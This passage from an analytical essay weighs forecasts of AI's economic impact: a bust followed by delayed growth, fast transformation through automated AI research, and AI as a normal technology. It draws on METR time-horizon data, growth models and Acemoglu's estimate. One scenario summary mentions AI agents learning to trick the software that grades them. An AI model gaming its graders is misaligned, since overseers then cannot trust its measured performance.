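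The blogger L Rudolf L comes closest to this view in *A History of the Future, 2025–2040*, published in early 2025. In his story, AI writes so much software by 2026 that software becomes nearly worthless. OpenAI then releases a model that many people in Silicon Valley hail as AGI, but it proves unreliable at long tasks. Investors lose interest in software companies, and the market corrects near the end of 2026.

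The bust lasts a few months. OpenAI raises another massive funding round in 2027 and is worth about $10 trillion by 2028. The US economy grows by 5 per cent a year in 2031 and 2032. Factories ship 40 million humanoid robots in 2033. By 2040 the world's manufacturing output is more than a thousand times its 2025 level, an average growth rate of 58 per cent a year.

He got the date of the market fall almost exactly right. In early November 2026 the Nasdaq share index entered a correction, meaning a fall of at least 10 per cent from its peak. On 20 November it dropped 5.28 per cent in a day and lost its remaining gains for the year, according to The Standard's *Has AI's honeymoon ended on Wall Street?* (2026). The seven largest technology companies had lost more than $4 trillion of market value in about six weeks.

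The causes were different from those in L Rudolf L's story. *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (Stanciuc, 2026) links the early November fall to the US midterm elections, in which voters backed limits on data centres. L Rudolf L had written that AI would not yet be a core issue in those elections. Analysts quoted in The Standard also blamed spending, debt and the lack of matching profits, which have little to do with the glut of software in his story. He also expected Anthropic to get surprisingly little attention from the rest of the industry, which hardly fits the company's record listing.

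*The next decades might be wild*, written in late 2022 by the AI safety researcher Marius Hobbhahn, describes a scenario in which transformative AI becomes feasible around 2036. The large effects are delayed, but there is no bust. In the 2020s AI consists of prototypes and powerful narrow tools, mostly for people who follow the field, and perhaps 5 per cent of companies rely mainly on it. Mass deployment comes in the 2030s, when AI does nearly all coding and robots take over manual trades. A pandemic, wars and the end of steady improvement in computer chips in the same decade do not slow AI much. Annual growth in world output first reaches 10 per cent in 2040.

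Adoption has already been faster than this. About 30 per cent of Americans were using AI less than four years after ChatGPT's release, according to Minval Politika's Russian version of a *Foreign Affairs* essay. Hobbhahn already thought by April 2023 that his dates were too late, and he expected many of the events he had put in the 2030s to happen before 2030.

In 2025 the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, wrote five scenarios for *The future of AI*, each with two endings. The scenario called Plateau includes a bust. Developers run out of good training data, AI agents learn to trick the software that grades them, and funding for large data centres dries up during 2026. In 2027 the leading company gambles on a training run with five times more computing power than any public model has used.

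In the first ending, the new model is only slightly better. AI shares "nosedive" from mid-2027, funding rounds collapse and start-ups fold, but the largest companies survive. Investors cautiously return during 2028, and by 2029 people think of AI as just another tool. Because no transformation follows the bust, this ending is closer to the ordinary-technology account. In the second ending, the gamble pays off and there is no bust, but criminals cause trouble by using freely available models for hacking.

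CFG's Big AI scenario has no bust either. Five American companies sell increasingly capable agents. By late 2028, many rich economies are growing modestly faster in one ending, and US growth is up by one percentage point in the other. In the Diplomacy scenario, governments, alarmed by safety incidents, bring about a pause in development.

CFG's Plateau scenario has matched events poorly so far. In it, capabilities level off by late 2026 amid a shortage of investment, but both capabilities and investment kept growing. The Big AI scenario has matched events better. In it, agents are in everyday business use by early 2027, but the official figures show no large productivity gains. Krugman wrote in November 2026 that the economic payoffs still weren't clear in the data.

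Transformer's forecasts cover only 2026. Jackson predicted that the bubble would "deflate — or actually pop", chiefly because the payoff would come too slowly to keep markets calm. He also worried that the damage would spread, because technology companies had moved more than $120 billion of data-centre spending off their balance sheets and into vehicles funded by Wall Street firms. He did not estimate how large the fall would be or how long it would last, and he did not describe the 2030s. In the same article, his colleague Shakeel Hashim predicted that the valuations of Anthropic and OpenAI would continue to soar, and that talk of an AI slowdown would be over by the end of the year.

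Both can claim to have been right. By Krugman's figures, shares in the largest cloud companies had fallen 27 per cent from their peak by early November. OpenAI's valuation rose from about $830 billion at the start of the year to nearly $1.4 trillion, but its annualised revenue grew faster, from about $20 billion to $50 billion. The ratio of valuation to revenue, which Jackson had put at 40, therefore fell to 28. That could count as deflation, even though the valuation itself rose.

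| Forecast | What rises | What falls, and for how long | The 2030s |
|---|---|---|---|
| L Rudolf L | AI coding, then valuations of AI companies | Technology shares in late 2026, for a few months | 5% US growth early on, then an automated robot economy |
| Hobbhahn | Narrow AI tools and assistants | No bust | Mass deployment, leading to 10% world growth in 2040 |
| CFG, Plateau, first ending | Reasoning models and coding agents | Funding from 2026 and AI shares from mid-2027, with recovery during 2028 | Not covered: the story ends in 2029 with AI as an everyday tool |
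| CFG, Big AI | Agents and the power of five companies | No bust | Not covered: the story ends in late 2028 |
| Transformer | Valuations, up to the start of 2026 | AI valuations in 2026, for an unstated time | Not covered |

L Rudolf L's story is the only one of these with both a market fall and a transformation. The delay in it comes from the physical world, not from the market fall. Robots need data from real homes and factories, and robot makers run into shortages of energy, land and permits.

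### Why the 2030s?

Those who expect the large effects in the 2030s have three reasons. The first is that computing power can keep accumulating after a bust. Suppose spending on AI chips halves after 2026 and stays there, while each dollar buys 30 per cent more computing power every year. Companies would buy 65 per cent as much computing power in 2027 as in 2026, then 85 per cent in 2028 and 110 per cent in 2029. Over those three years they would buy 2.6 times as much as in 2026, so the world would have considerably more AI computing power at the end of the decade than before the bust, even after scrapping the oldest chips.

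This works only if the bust is moderate. If spending fell by 90 per cent, three years of purchases would come to about half of what companies bought in 2026, and the total stock would shrink as chips wore out. Railways and optical fibre could go unused for a decade and still be useful later. In AI, only the buildings and power connections would last that long, so they may be more useful after a bust than the chips.

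Firms also need time to reorganize around AI. In L Rudolf L's scenario, some companies dismiss large numbers of staff and then discover that one of them had essential knowledge that was never written down. Other managers see this and stop hiring instead of dismissing people, so the change happens only as fast as staff retire or leave. Laws that require a human to approve decisions slow it further.

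Third, research doesn't stop when share prices fall. Even in CFG's Plateau scenario, developers keep finding ways to fit capable models onto phones and laptops. It is harder to say how much a crash would slow the most expensive research.

If a bust came in 2027, funding took one to three years to recover and firms then took five to ten years to reorganise, the large effects would come between 2033 and 2040. Most of that delay comes from reorganisation, which would take time with or without a bust. The large effects would come around 2030, even after a crash, if firms could adapt in two years, and in the 2050s or later if they needed thirty.

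The main argument for a long wait comes from past technologies. Minval Politika's article notes that businesses could buy computers from the 1950s, but growth didn't pick up noticeably until the 1990s. It adds that AI, by contrast, arrived when most people already owned a device to run it on. The article still predicts a crash, after which the weakest companies will leave and a sturdier industry will emerge.

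### Can the account be wrong?

The main objection to "hype, then a trough, then success" is that almost any outcome fits it. A fall in AI shares can be read as the start of the trough, and a recovery as a sign that the real trough is still ahead. If businesses find AI useful, they can be described as climbing out of the trough, and if they don't, as still in it. The market fall of autumn 2026 could be the bust itself, the first stage of a larger one or a blip like the one in L Rudolf L's story, and all three are compatible with the delayed-impact account.

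A fall in prices also wouldn't favour this account over the simple bubble account, since both predict it. If each gives an 80 per cent chance of a crash by 2028, a crash by then wouldn't change the odds between them. The two differ only on what happens afterwards, so a crash may give the delayed-impact account more credibility than it should.

This objection applies only partly to the forecasts above. None gives the size of the fall, and "deflate" could mean anything from 10 per cent to 80. But CFG and L Rudolf L give dates and durations, so readers can tell that Plateau was wrong about 2026. Hobbhahn's forecast of 10 per cent world growth in 2040 is the easiest to check, though he no longer stands by the timetable it came from.

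Even without dates, this view would be wrong if AI transformed the economy before any bust, or if companies largely gave up on AI after one. The second is hard to establish in practice, because a defender can always reply that the large effects are still to come. To make the view testable, a forecaster has to commit to specific sizes and dates, such as a fall of at least half in AI shares by 2029, followed by a year of 10 per cent growth in world output before 2040.

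Forecasters who estimate the chance of a bust, and then the chance of growth after it, may find that they believe the whole story less than they thought. Someone who gives the bust a 60 per cent chance, and growth a 40 per cent chance if the bust happens, should give the full sequence only a 24 per cent chance.

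## The view that transformation comes soon and without a long pause

The delayed-impact account gets most of its delay from the years that firms need to reorganise. On the fast-transformation account, AI is about to take over the research that improves AI, and the resulting systems will be good enough to make those years much shorter. The expected sequence is:

1. AI systems write nearly all the code at AI companies.
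2. They take over the rest of the research, so progress speeds up.
3. Soon afterwards, AI can do almost any job better and more cheaply than a person.
4. World output grows by tens of per cent a year, because AI workers can produce more AI workers.

The best-known version of this view comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026) reported that all the group's forecasters now thought a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. This milestone is reached when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI.

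The companies themselves give similar dates. OpenAI hopes to build an AI researcher by March 2028, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gives a 60 per cent chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system could build its own successor unaided. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) counts his forecast among the better evidence for acceleration, though Clark's company sells AI systems. All three dates are for the second step in the list.

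### Capability through late 2026

The most quoted measure of progress is METR's time horizon. METR times skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to AI models. A model with a 50 per cent time horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time at tasks that take people two hours.

In January METR (2026) found that the horizon had doubled every 131 days since 2023, which is nearly sevenfold a year. With its older set of tasks, the estimate was a doubling every 165 days, or less than fivefold a year. The change of tasks also lowered the estimated horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35 and 57 per cent and raised GPT-5's by 55 per cent, so the estimate for any single model is rough.

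Doublings of the time horizon also vary in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian 2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 models on 228 tasks without assuming that each doubling in human time makes a task equally harder for AI. Tasks that take people 2 minutes were nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. Some of the early growth in horizons probably came from this easier range, but the best models of 2026 are well past it.

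They have also been running out of tasks. When a model rarely fails, its estimated horizon depends on a few very long tasks, so small accidents can change it a lot. METR responded in November with *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and that some capabilities were still improving exponentially. The models did worse where success depends on judgement. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful.

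The other common measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the research organisation Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks on one scale. A five-point rise corresponds to about one doubling of METR's 80 per cent time horizon, the length of task at which a model succeeds four times in five. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, which would make Opus 4.8's horizon about nine times as long.

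The most important recent reading comes from inside Anthropic, where METR spent 11 weeks and saw results for unreleased models. On Anthropic's own version of the index, scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration, in which case AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast (1 + 0.8 × 0.9).

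This estimate deserves some caution. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The acceleration is also much harder to see without the unreleased models. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who accepts METR's conclusion, concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models could be read as showing a single jump with no lasting change of pace.

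The acceleration may have other causes. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam argues that much of Anthropic's public acceleration came from catching up with its rivals. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it. METR is confident that training compute didn't start growing faster, but a company can also spend more on staff, data and experiments.

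Anthropic hasn't disputed the doubling. In the public version of its August risk report, it said AI had sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that Anthropic called a factor above two plausible in the private version, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of that version's figures. Sam McCandlish, another co-founder, agreed with many of METR's findings but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was helping, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He defended the redactions by saying the details would help others go faster.

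### From test scores to real research

Naam's main objection is that benchmarks exaggerate what AI can do at work. OpenAI and Google have begun to publish their agents' success rates on tasks set by their own staff. Naam estimates that the agents reach 80 per cent success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. He had already raised the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. The task lengths inferred from benchmark scores are 33 times as long as the OpenAI figure and 41 times as long as the Google figure.

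Part of that gap is expected because METR times generally skilled programmers, and an expert who knows a project can be up to ten times as fast. That still leaves a factor of three or four unexplained.

Naam adds that the real-world figure is growing much more slowly than the benchmarks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives a more optimistic impression, with success on two-to-four-hour tasks doubling between March and October. Drawing a standard S-shaped (logistic) curve through OpenAI's published percentages reconciles the two and gives the rough estimates in the last two rows of the table.

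| OpenAI's research tasks | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Task length at 50% success (estimate) | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Task length at 80% success (estimate) | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

On this estimate, the 50 per cent horizon doubled about every five months, fairly close to the benchmark trend, while the 80 per cent horizon hardly moved. The 80 per cent row is less certain because it extends the curve to tasks much shorter than those in the data. But it fits Naam's complaint that agents are getting better at hard tasks faster than they are becoming reliable at easy ones.

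An agent that fails half the time is still useful if a researcher can check its work quickly, but much less useful to a company that wants to do without researchers. OpenAI's agents succeeded in 79 per cent of their attempts to monitor training runs but only 25 per cent of their attempts to write code for the systems that run finished models. Naam's evidence is therefore stronger against full automation in 2027 than against a large speed-up by then.

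### When does AI research feed itself?

Better AI speeds up AI research, which produces better AI. The mathematician I.J. Good concluded in 1965 that a machine cleverer than people would design still better machines and set off an "intelligence explosion". Such an explosion isn't guaranteed, because each discovery may make the next one harder to find.

Cunningham, an economist at METR, and his co-authors work out the condition under which AI progress would keep accelerating even if the number of researchers and chips stopped growing. The loop runs through algorithmic efficiency, which is higher when developers need less training compute to reach a given capability. In simplified notation, progress accelerates by itself if

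r × e × c > 1

- r is the percentage gain in algorithmic efficiency from 1 per cent more research effort. Both have roughly tripled every year, so r is about 1.
- e is the proportional gain in research effort from one more point on Epoch's index.
- c is the number of index points gained when algorithmic efficiency rises by a factor of about 2.7 (the base of natural logarithms). Epoch's data suggest 6.5.

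The loop therefore sustains itself if each extra index point makes research more than about 15 per cent more productive (e above about 0.15). Tripling algorithmic efficiency adds about seven points, and seven compounded 15 per cent gains would roughly triple research effort, which is enough to triple efficiency again.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the real figure has been about 9 per cent since coding agents appeared in early 2025. Anthropic's engineers reported that AI had made them four times as productive by the spring of 2026, after the index had risen 16 points. The strength of the loop is then ln 4 ÷ 16 × 6.5, or about 0.56. Even that is probably too high, because Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold figure an overestimate. But they expect e to keep rising, because recent models help researchers far more than early ones did.

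With a loop of 0.56, a gain in efficiency leads to a second gain 0.56 times as large as the first, then a third 0.31 times as large as the first, and so on. The total is about 2.3 times the original gain. Feedback can thus roughly double the pace of progress without causing runaway growth, so METR's finding at Anthropic doesn't show that the threshold has been passed. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) makes the same point with a "reproduction number" like that of an epidemic. It adds that a company could cross the threshold before any acceleration became visible.

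Newer figures from Anthropic look stronger. By autumn, staff with access to its best internal model reported a twelvefold gain in productivity, double the gain they reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. That doubling would put the loop over the threshold if the newer model scores less than about 4.5 points above Mythos 5.

But people are bad at judging how much AI helps them. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier survey of Anthropic staff and found that it provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of its small sample and the framing of its questions. OpenAI asked its researchers a better question, which was how much of their team's headcount they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40 per cent. By that estimate, a team of 60 with agents is worth about as much as a team of 100 without them, or about 1.67 times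 as much per person.

Output figures are also hard to interpret. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Thomas Kwa of METR argues that if work other than coding takes half of an engineer's day and is a strict bottleneck, even instant coding can't more than double her output. In that case, an eightfold rise in merged code means either that AI has also sped up the other work or that much of the extra code is less valuable.

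A loop above one might not stay above one. AI is best at problems whose solutions can be checked quickly, such as making code run faster on a chip, and some of these leave little room for improvement. Code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast. If AI eliminated half of the cost of training but couldn't reduce the other half, efficiency would double and then stop improving. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. Political resistance or shortages of computing power or data could also end a growth spurt.

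### From automated research to explosive growth

Self-improving AI research could also leave the economy largely unchanged. Cunningham and colleagues think acceleration is more likely at first in "narrow" capabilities, such as coding and mathematics, than in the broad ones that most jobs need. METR's results on judgement support this view. The fast-transformation view depends on AI doing ordinary work as well as research.

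A standard growth model explains why that would matter so much. It calculates output from technology, capital and labour:

output = technology × capital^0.35 × labour^0.65

With the same number of workers, 100 times as much capital produces only about 5 times the output (100^0.35). Countries can't get rich just by adding machines, because they run short of workers to use them. But if AI and robots can replace all human labour, machines supply both capital and labour. The exponents for the two inputs then add up to 1, so 100 times as many machines produce 100 times the output.

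The answer depends heavily on how fully machines can replace human work. If human work has an exponent of 0.1 in the production function and machines have an exponent of 0.9, then 100 times as many machines produce 63 times the output. But if every product needs a fixed amount of human time, extra machines add nothing once all the available human time is in use. People who expect AI to behave like an ordinary technology rely on bottlenecks like this.

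Even machines that were perfect substitutes for workers would not guarantee explosive growth. When machines do all the work, the growth rate is the share of output invested, times the yearly output from each dollar of machines, minus the share of machines that wears out each year. If people invest a quarter of output and 20 per cent of machines wear out annually, growth of 30 per cent requires each dollar of machines to produce $2 a year (0.25 × 2 − 0.2 = 0.3). A robot that cost $30,000, including its computing power, would therefore have to produce $60,000 a year, which is well under half of what an average American worker produces. That seems achievable for a machine that can do the whole job, but nobody sells one yet.

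Growth would accelerate because some of the new machines would work as scientists and engineers, improving technology as their number grew. Doubling the machines would then more than double output, and the extra output would allow the next doubling to happen sooner. In both Davidson's 2021 report and Erdil and Besiroglu's paper, explosive growth results from this combination of replaceable labour and improving technology.

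Cunningham and colleagues include a similar loop in their extended model. Better AI raises output, higher output pays for more chips and data, and these produce better AI. If the loop is strong enough, progress can accelerate even without better algorithms. This result assumes that computing power grows in proportion to the output available to buy it. They don't estimate this version because it needs five more numbers that nobody has measured well. They expect the loop through the wider economy to be slower than the one inside the laboratories.

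A smaller version already operates inside AI companies, where revenue pays for computing power. Todd (2026) calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of 8-fold when he wrote. Growth has since slowed. At their third-quarter pace, Anthropic and OpenAI would grow a little less than fivefold a year, close to the 2025 rate.

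### AI Futures' dates and record

AI Futures published its scenario, *AI 2027*, in April 2025. In it, AI companies fully automate coding and then reach superintelligence during 2027. The group's forecasts have changed considerably since publication. One of its milestones is the "automated coder", the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI to write code.

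| Forecast made | Milestone | Expected date |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025, *AI 2027* | Full coding automation, then superintelligence | During 2027 |
| Around the start of 2026, Kokotajlo | Automated coder | Late 2029 (median) |
| April 2026, Kokotajlo | Automated coder | Mid-2028 (median) |
| August 2026, Kokotajlo | Superhuman AI researcher | 50% chance before 2029 |
| November 2026, all authors | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably in 2027 |

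Some of these changes came from data and some from impressions. In Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also cut the horizon an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At a four-month doubling time, the second change alone brings the date forward by about six months.

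By August the group had lost some confidence in the method. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it was unclear which time horizon, if any, corresponded to an automated coder. They began to extrapolate from how much AI speeds up programmers and from AI companies' revenue. The November change followed METR's report on Anthropic, so it depends on evidence that outsiders mostly can't check.

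The group grades its own predictions, which is rare. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, complain that the field has too few resolved forecasts to tell who is well calibrated. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found in February that progress on the scenario's quantitative measures was about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. They raised this to about 75 per cent in July after a preliminary look at newer data. At 65 per cent, the scenario's takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, and they expected slower growth in computing power and staff to delay it further unless AI compensated for the slowdown.

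In November the group calculated that AI was already speeding up research by as much as the scenario had predicted for five months later. But Naam finds that the scenario overestimates the length of real tasks AI can do by a factor of more than 100. The forecast has done well on the speed-up, if METR is right, but badly on the work AI can do unaided, which matters more for replacing researchers. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz, who is hardly a sceptic, still puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent. That estimate seems to fit the evidence better than "probably" does.

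### Why a market fall might not matter

If AI Futures is right about 2027, a market fall has little time to slow AI research. The companies already have the data centres they would use for most of that year's research, and could keep running them even if shareholders lost money. Revenue can pay for much of the rest, at least at Anthropic, which nearly covers its operating costs. AI Futures makes an exception in its forecast for a deliberate slowdown, which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for with the support of OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

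AI companies kept working through the market drop in November. Mowshowitz's *AI #196* covers the drop alongside OpenAI's new Astra 6.2 model and the strong early reception of Google's Gemini Neon. This is weak evidence against a long pause, since the companies had spent the money for those models months earlier.

The strength of the feedback loop matters more. If it is above one, progress accelerates even if companies never buy another chip, and a crash would at most delay it. If it is 0.56, progress still depends on growing inputs. In the model, halving the growth of staff and computing power would eventually halve the growth of algorithmic efficiency. OpenAI is making large losses, so it needs investors to keep those inputs growing.

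## The view that AI is an ordinary technology with effects spread over decades

Most of the evidence for a fast transformation comes from inside AI companies. On the ordinary-technology view, the transformation will be slow once AI moves beyond those companies. The main text for this view is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published two weeks after *AI 2027*.

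Narayanan and Kapoor call AI "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet are, and they expect it to transform the economy over decades. A technology can do that without producing explosive growth. If AI doubled the output of the average worker over 40 years, it would add about 1.7 percentage points to annual growth, nearly doubling the usual rate in a rich country. The same doubling in ten years would add about 7 points a year.

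Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, unlike Zitron's and Marcus's, doesn't depend on AI ceasing to improve. They expect slow effects even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly, so they don't count the quality of a new model as evidence for or against their view. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they complain about readers who came round to their view because GPT-5 was disappointing.

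### Four stages between the laboratory and the economy

Narayanan and Kapoor divide AI's route into the economy into four stages. The table is based on Narayanan's slides for a World Bank conference, which were also titled *AI as Normal Technology*.

| Stage | Example | How to measure it | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd into the same few ideas |
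| Product | An AI code editor | Experiments on how much it helps users | Unreliability, and the last details that make a product usable |
| Adoption | Individuals build simple apps with AI | Surveys | People need time to learn, and worry about safety |
| Reorganisation | Services tailored to each person | Economic statistics | Company structures, laws and norms |

A good AI method may still need a lot of work before it becomes a good product. AI can pass the bar exam, the qualifying test for American lawyers, but legal work differs from answering exam questions, and a tool for it must also avoid inventing cases.

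Then people have to change their habits. Nearly a year after OpenAI released its "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1 per cent of ChatGPT's users used them on any given day. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* also discusses a survey in which most American doctors reported using AI. Much of that use was mundane, such as transcribing dictated notes. In 2024 only 12 per cent had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11 per cent the year before. These figures are now rather old, but they show how much user numbers can overstate change.

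Reorganisation is the least predictable stage because it needs many people to act together. US air traffic control still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks of keeping it are obvious, and a better invention would do little to speed up its replacement.

Slow adoption can also hold back invention. Narayanan argues that AI has finished learning from the internet and now has to learn by doing, as self-driving cars did over decades. Developers discover many rare failures only when people use a product, but they can't release a dangerous product widely until those failures are fixed. *Lab vs. Life*, a commentary on the essay, contrasts this back-and-forth between development and use with *AI 2027*, in which a company develops superintelligence in relative isolation. The argument is weaker for coding and mathematics, where a model can practise inside a computer and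 check its own answers.

### Acemoglu's estimate

Narayanan and Kapoor don't forecast a growth rate. Daron Acemoglu does, in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), and his number is very small. His basic formula is:

productivity gain = share of the economy's tasks affected × average cost saving on those tasks

To estimate the share of tasks affected, he started from research suggesting that AI could help with about 20 per cent of tasks in the US economy. He assumed that companies would find it profitable to use AI for 23 per cent of those tasks, or 4.6 per cent of all tasks, within ten years.

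He estimated the saving by averaging the results of experiments with professional writers and customer-support staff, which gave a 27 per cent cut in labour costs. Labour makes up a little over half the cost of the affected tasks, so the overall saving on them is about 14.4 per cent. Multiplying that by the affected tasks' share of the economy gives a total saving of 0.66 per cent over ten years, so work that used to cost $100 would cost $99.34.

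Acemoglu then lowered the figure to at most 0.53 per cent, because some tasks are harder for AI to learn than those in the experiments. Output would rise more than productivity, by roughly 1 to 1.6 per cent, because companies would also invest in more equipment.

The table shows what happens to the 0.66 per cent with other inputs.

| | Share of tasks | Cost saving | Productivity gain over ten years |
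|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's inputs | 4.6% | 14.4% | 0.66% |
| Three times the share | 13.8% | 14.4% | 2.0% |
| Every task AI could help with | 19.9% | 14.4% | 2.9% |
| Three times both | 13.8% | 43.2% | 6.0% |
| Half of all tasks, at half the cost | 50% | 50% | 25% |

An economist who thinks both inputs should be three times higher therefore gets nine times the gain. The last row is slightly misleading because the formula is accurate only for small changes. If total costs fall by a quarter, the same resources produce a third more (1 ÷ 0.75 = 1.33), or 2.9 per cent a year for ten years. That would be extraordinary, but still far from explosive growth. To reach 26 per cent a year this way, total costs would have to fall by 90 per cent.

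The formula covers only savings on work that people already do, so it leaves out new products, new kinds of task and faster research, any of which could matter more. If AI sped up research enough to raise annual productivity growth from 1 per cent to 1.5 per cent, productivity after ten years would be 5 per cent higher than without AI, more than seven times Acemoglu's whole estimate. He knew about these effects but expected little from them within a decade. He also warned that some new tasks, such as designing manipulative advertising, could raise measured output while making people worse off.

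### Why a huge speed-up in some tasks may achieve little

Two tasks are complements when doing more of one is of little use without the other. Suppose an economy has 100 equally capable workers, and every product needs equal amounts of design and assembly, so 50 people do each. AI then learns to do all the design instantly and for free. The 50 designers can move to assembly, so output doubles. After that, further improvements in AI design don't increase output.

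In general, AI can multiply output by at most 1 divided by the share of the work that people still have to do. If that share is a tenth, output can grow at most tenfold.

*Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2026) applies this idea to office work. It describes such work as a sandwich with three layers: deciding what to make, making it, and delivering it, which includes checking the result and taking responsibility for it. Deciding and delivering both require a deep understanding of the code and the business, according to Wladawsky-Berger's (2026) summary of the essay. In Mounk's interview *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan puts each layer at about a third of the work. If AI made the middle layer instant, output could rise by only half (1 ÷ ⅔ = 1.5).

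Narayanan says AI already writes most code, yet the number of employed software engineers is still growing, perhaps a little more slowly than before. The time saved on coding has gone into the other two layers, deciding and delivering. The growth in employment counts against the prediction that engineers would lose their jobs once AI could code. It is weaker evidence that deciding and delivering will always need people, since employment could also be growing because cheaper software sells better.

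Radiology is a similar case. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. Narayanan's slides cite projections that the profession will grow for decades, and he doubts this is because radiologists still beat AI at some particular skill.

Other bottlenecks are physical. An AI architect could finish the plans for a hospital overnight, but the builders would still need land, permits, steel and time for the concrete to set. Medicine needs experiments on people. If a new drug takes three years in the laboratory and seven in clinical trials, AI that made the laboratory work instant would cut the total from ten years to seven. Regulators require the trials, but even without that requirement, it would take years to learn whether a drug is safe for long-term use.

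Some gains also cancel out. If both sides in a lawsuit use AI to produce ten times as many documents, the lawyers become more productive but neither client is better off.

### Could AI remove the bottlenecks?

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the AI Futures Project, disputes both the slow diffusion and the strict speed limits. Its writer, the blogger Scott Alexander, also co-wrote *AI 2027*. People who expect fast change see a bottleneck as a task that AI hasn't learned yet. The formula for complements allows for this view. Halving the human share of the work doubles the limit on output, whether the share falls from half to a quarter or from 2 per cent to 1. The effects could therefore look modest for years and then grow very quickly as AI took over the last few tasks.

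Accountability might need fewer people than Narayanan and Kapoor suppose. A company needs someone to blame for a failure, but one person can answer for the work of many AI agents. Mounk asks Narayanan why companies designed around AI from the start would still need as much human judgement as companies use today. If they didn't, the slow pace of change at existing companies would hardly matter, because the newcomers would take their customers. I find it hard to see what would stop this in, say, advertising or simple software. Banks and hospitals are different because new ones need the same licences as existing ones.

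Waiting times also limit AI's effects less than they seem to. Suppose one drug in ten now succeeds in trials, and better selection of candidates with AI raises that to five in ten. The same number of trials would then produce five times as many medicines, although the first would still arrive seven years later. Such a bottleneck delays the gains more than it reduces them, which fits the delayed-impact account at least as well as the ordinary-technology one.

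Dario Amodei of Anthropic accepts much of the argument about adoption. At a summit in India in February 2026, he blamed slow deployment on operational frictions, regulatory uncertainty and institutional inertia, according to Outlook India's *AI’s Real Test Is Diffusion, Not Disruption* (2026). But he has also wondered whether AI could raise growth in rich countries to around 10 per cent, according to The New Indian Express's *AI speeds ahead, while governments and businesses struggle to catch up*. He and Narayanan see the same obstacles but disagree about how long they will last.

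Slow adoption offers less protection against misuse. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that an attacker can do harm without waiting for any organisation to adopt AI. Their argument that AI will affect jobs and output slowly doesn't apply to cyberattacks, against which they rely on better defences.

### What the models of 2026 change

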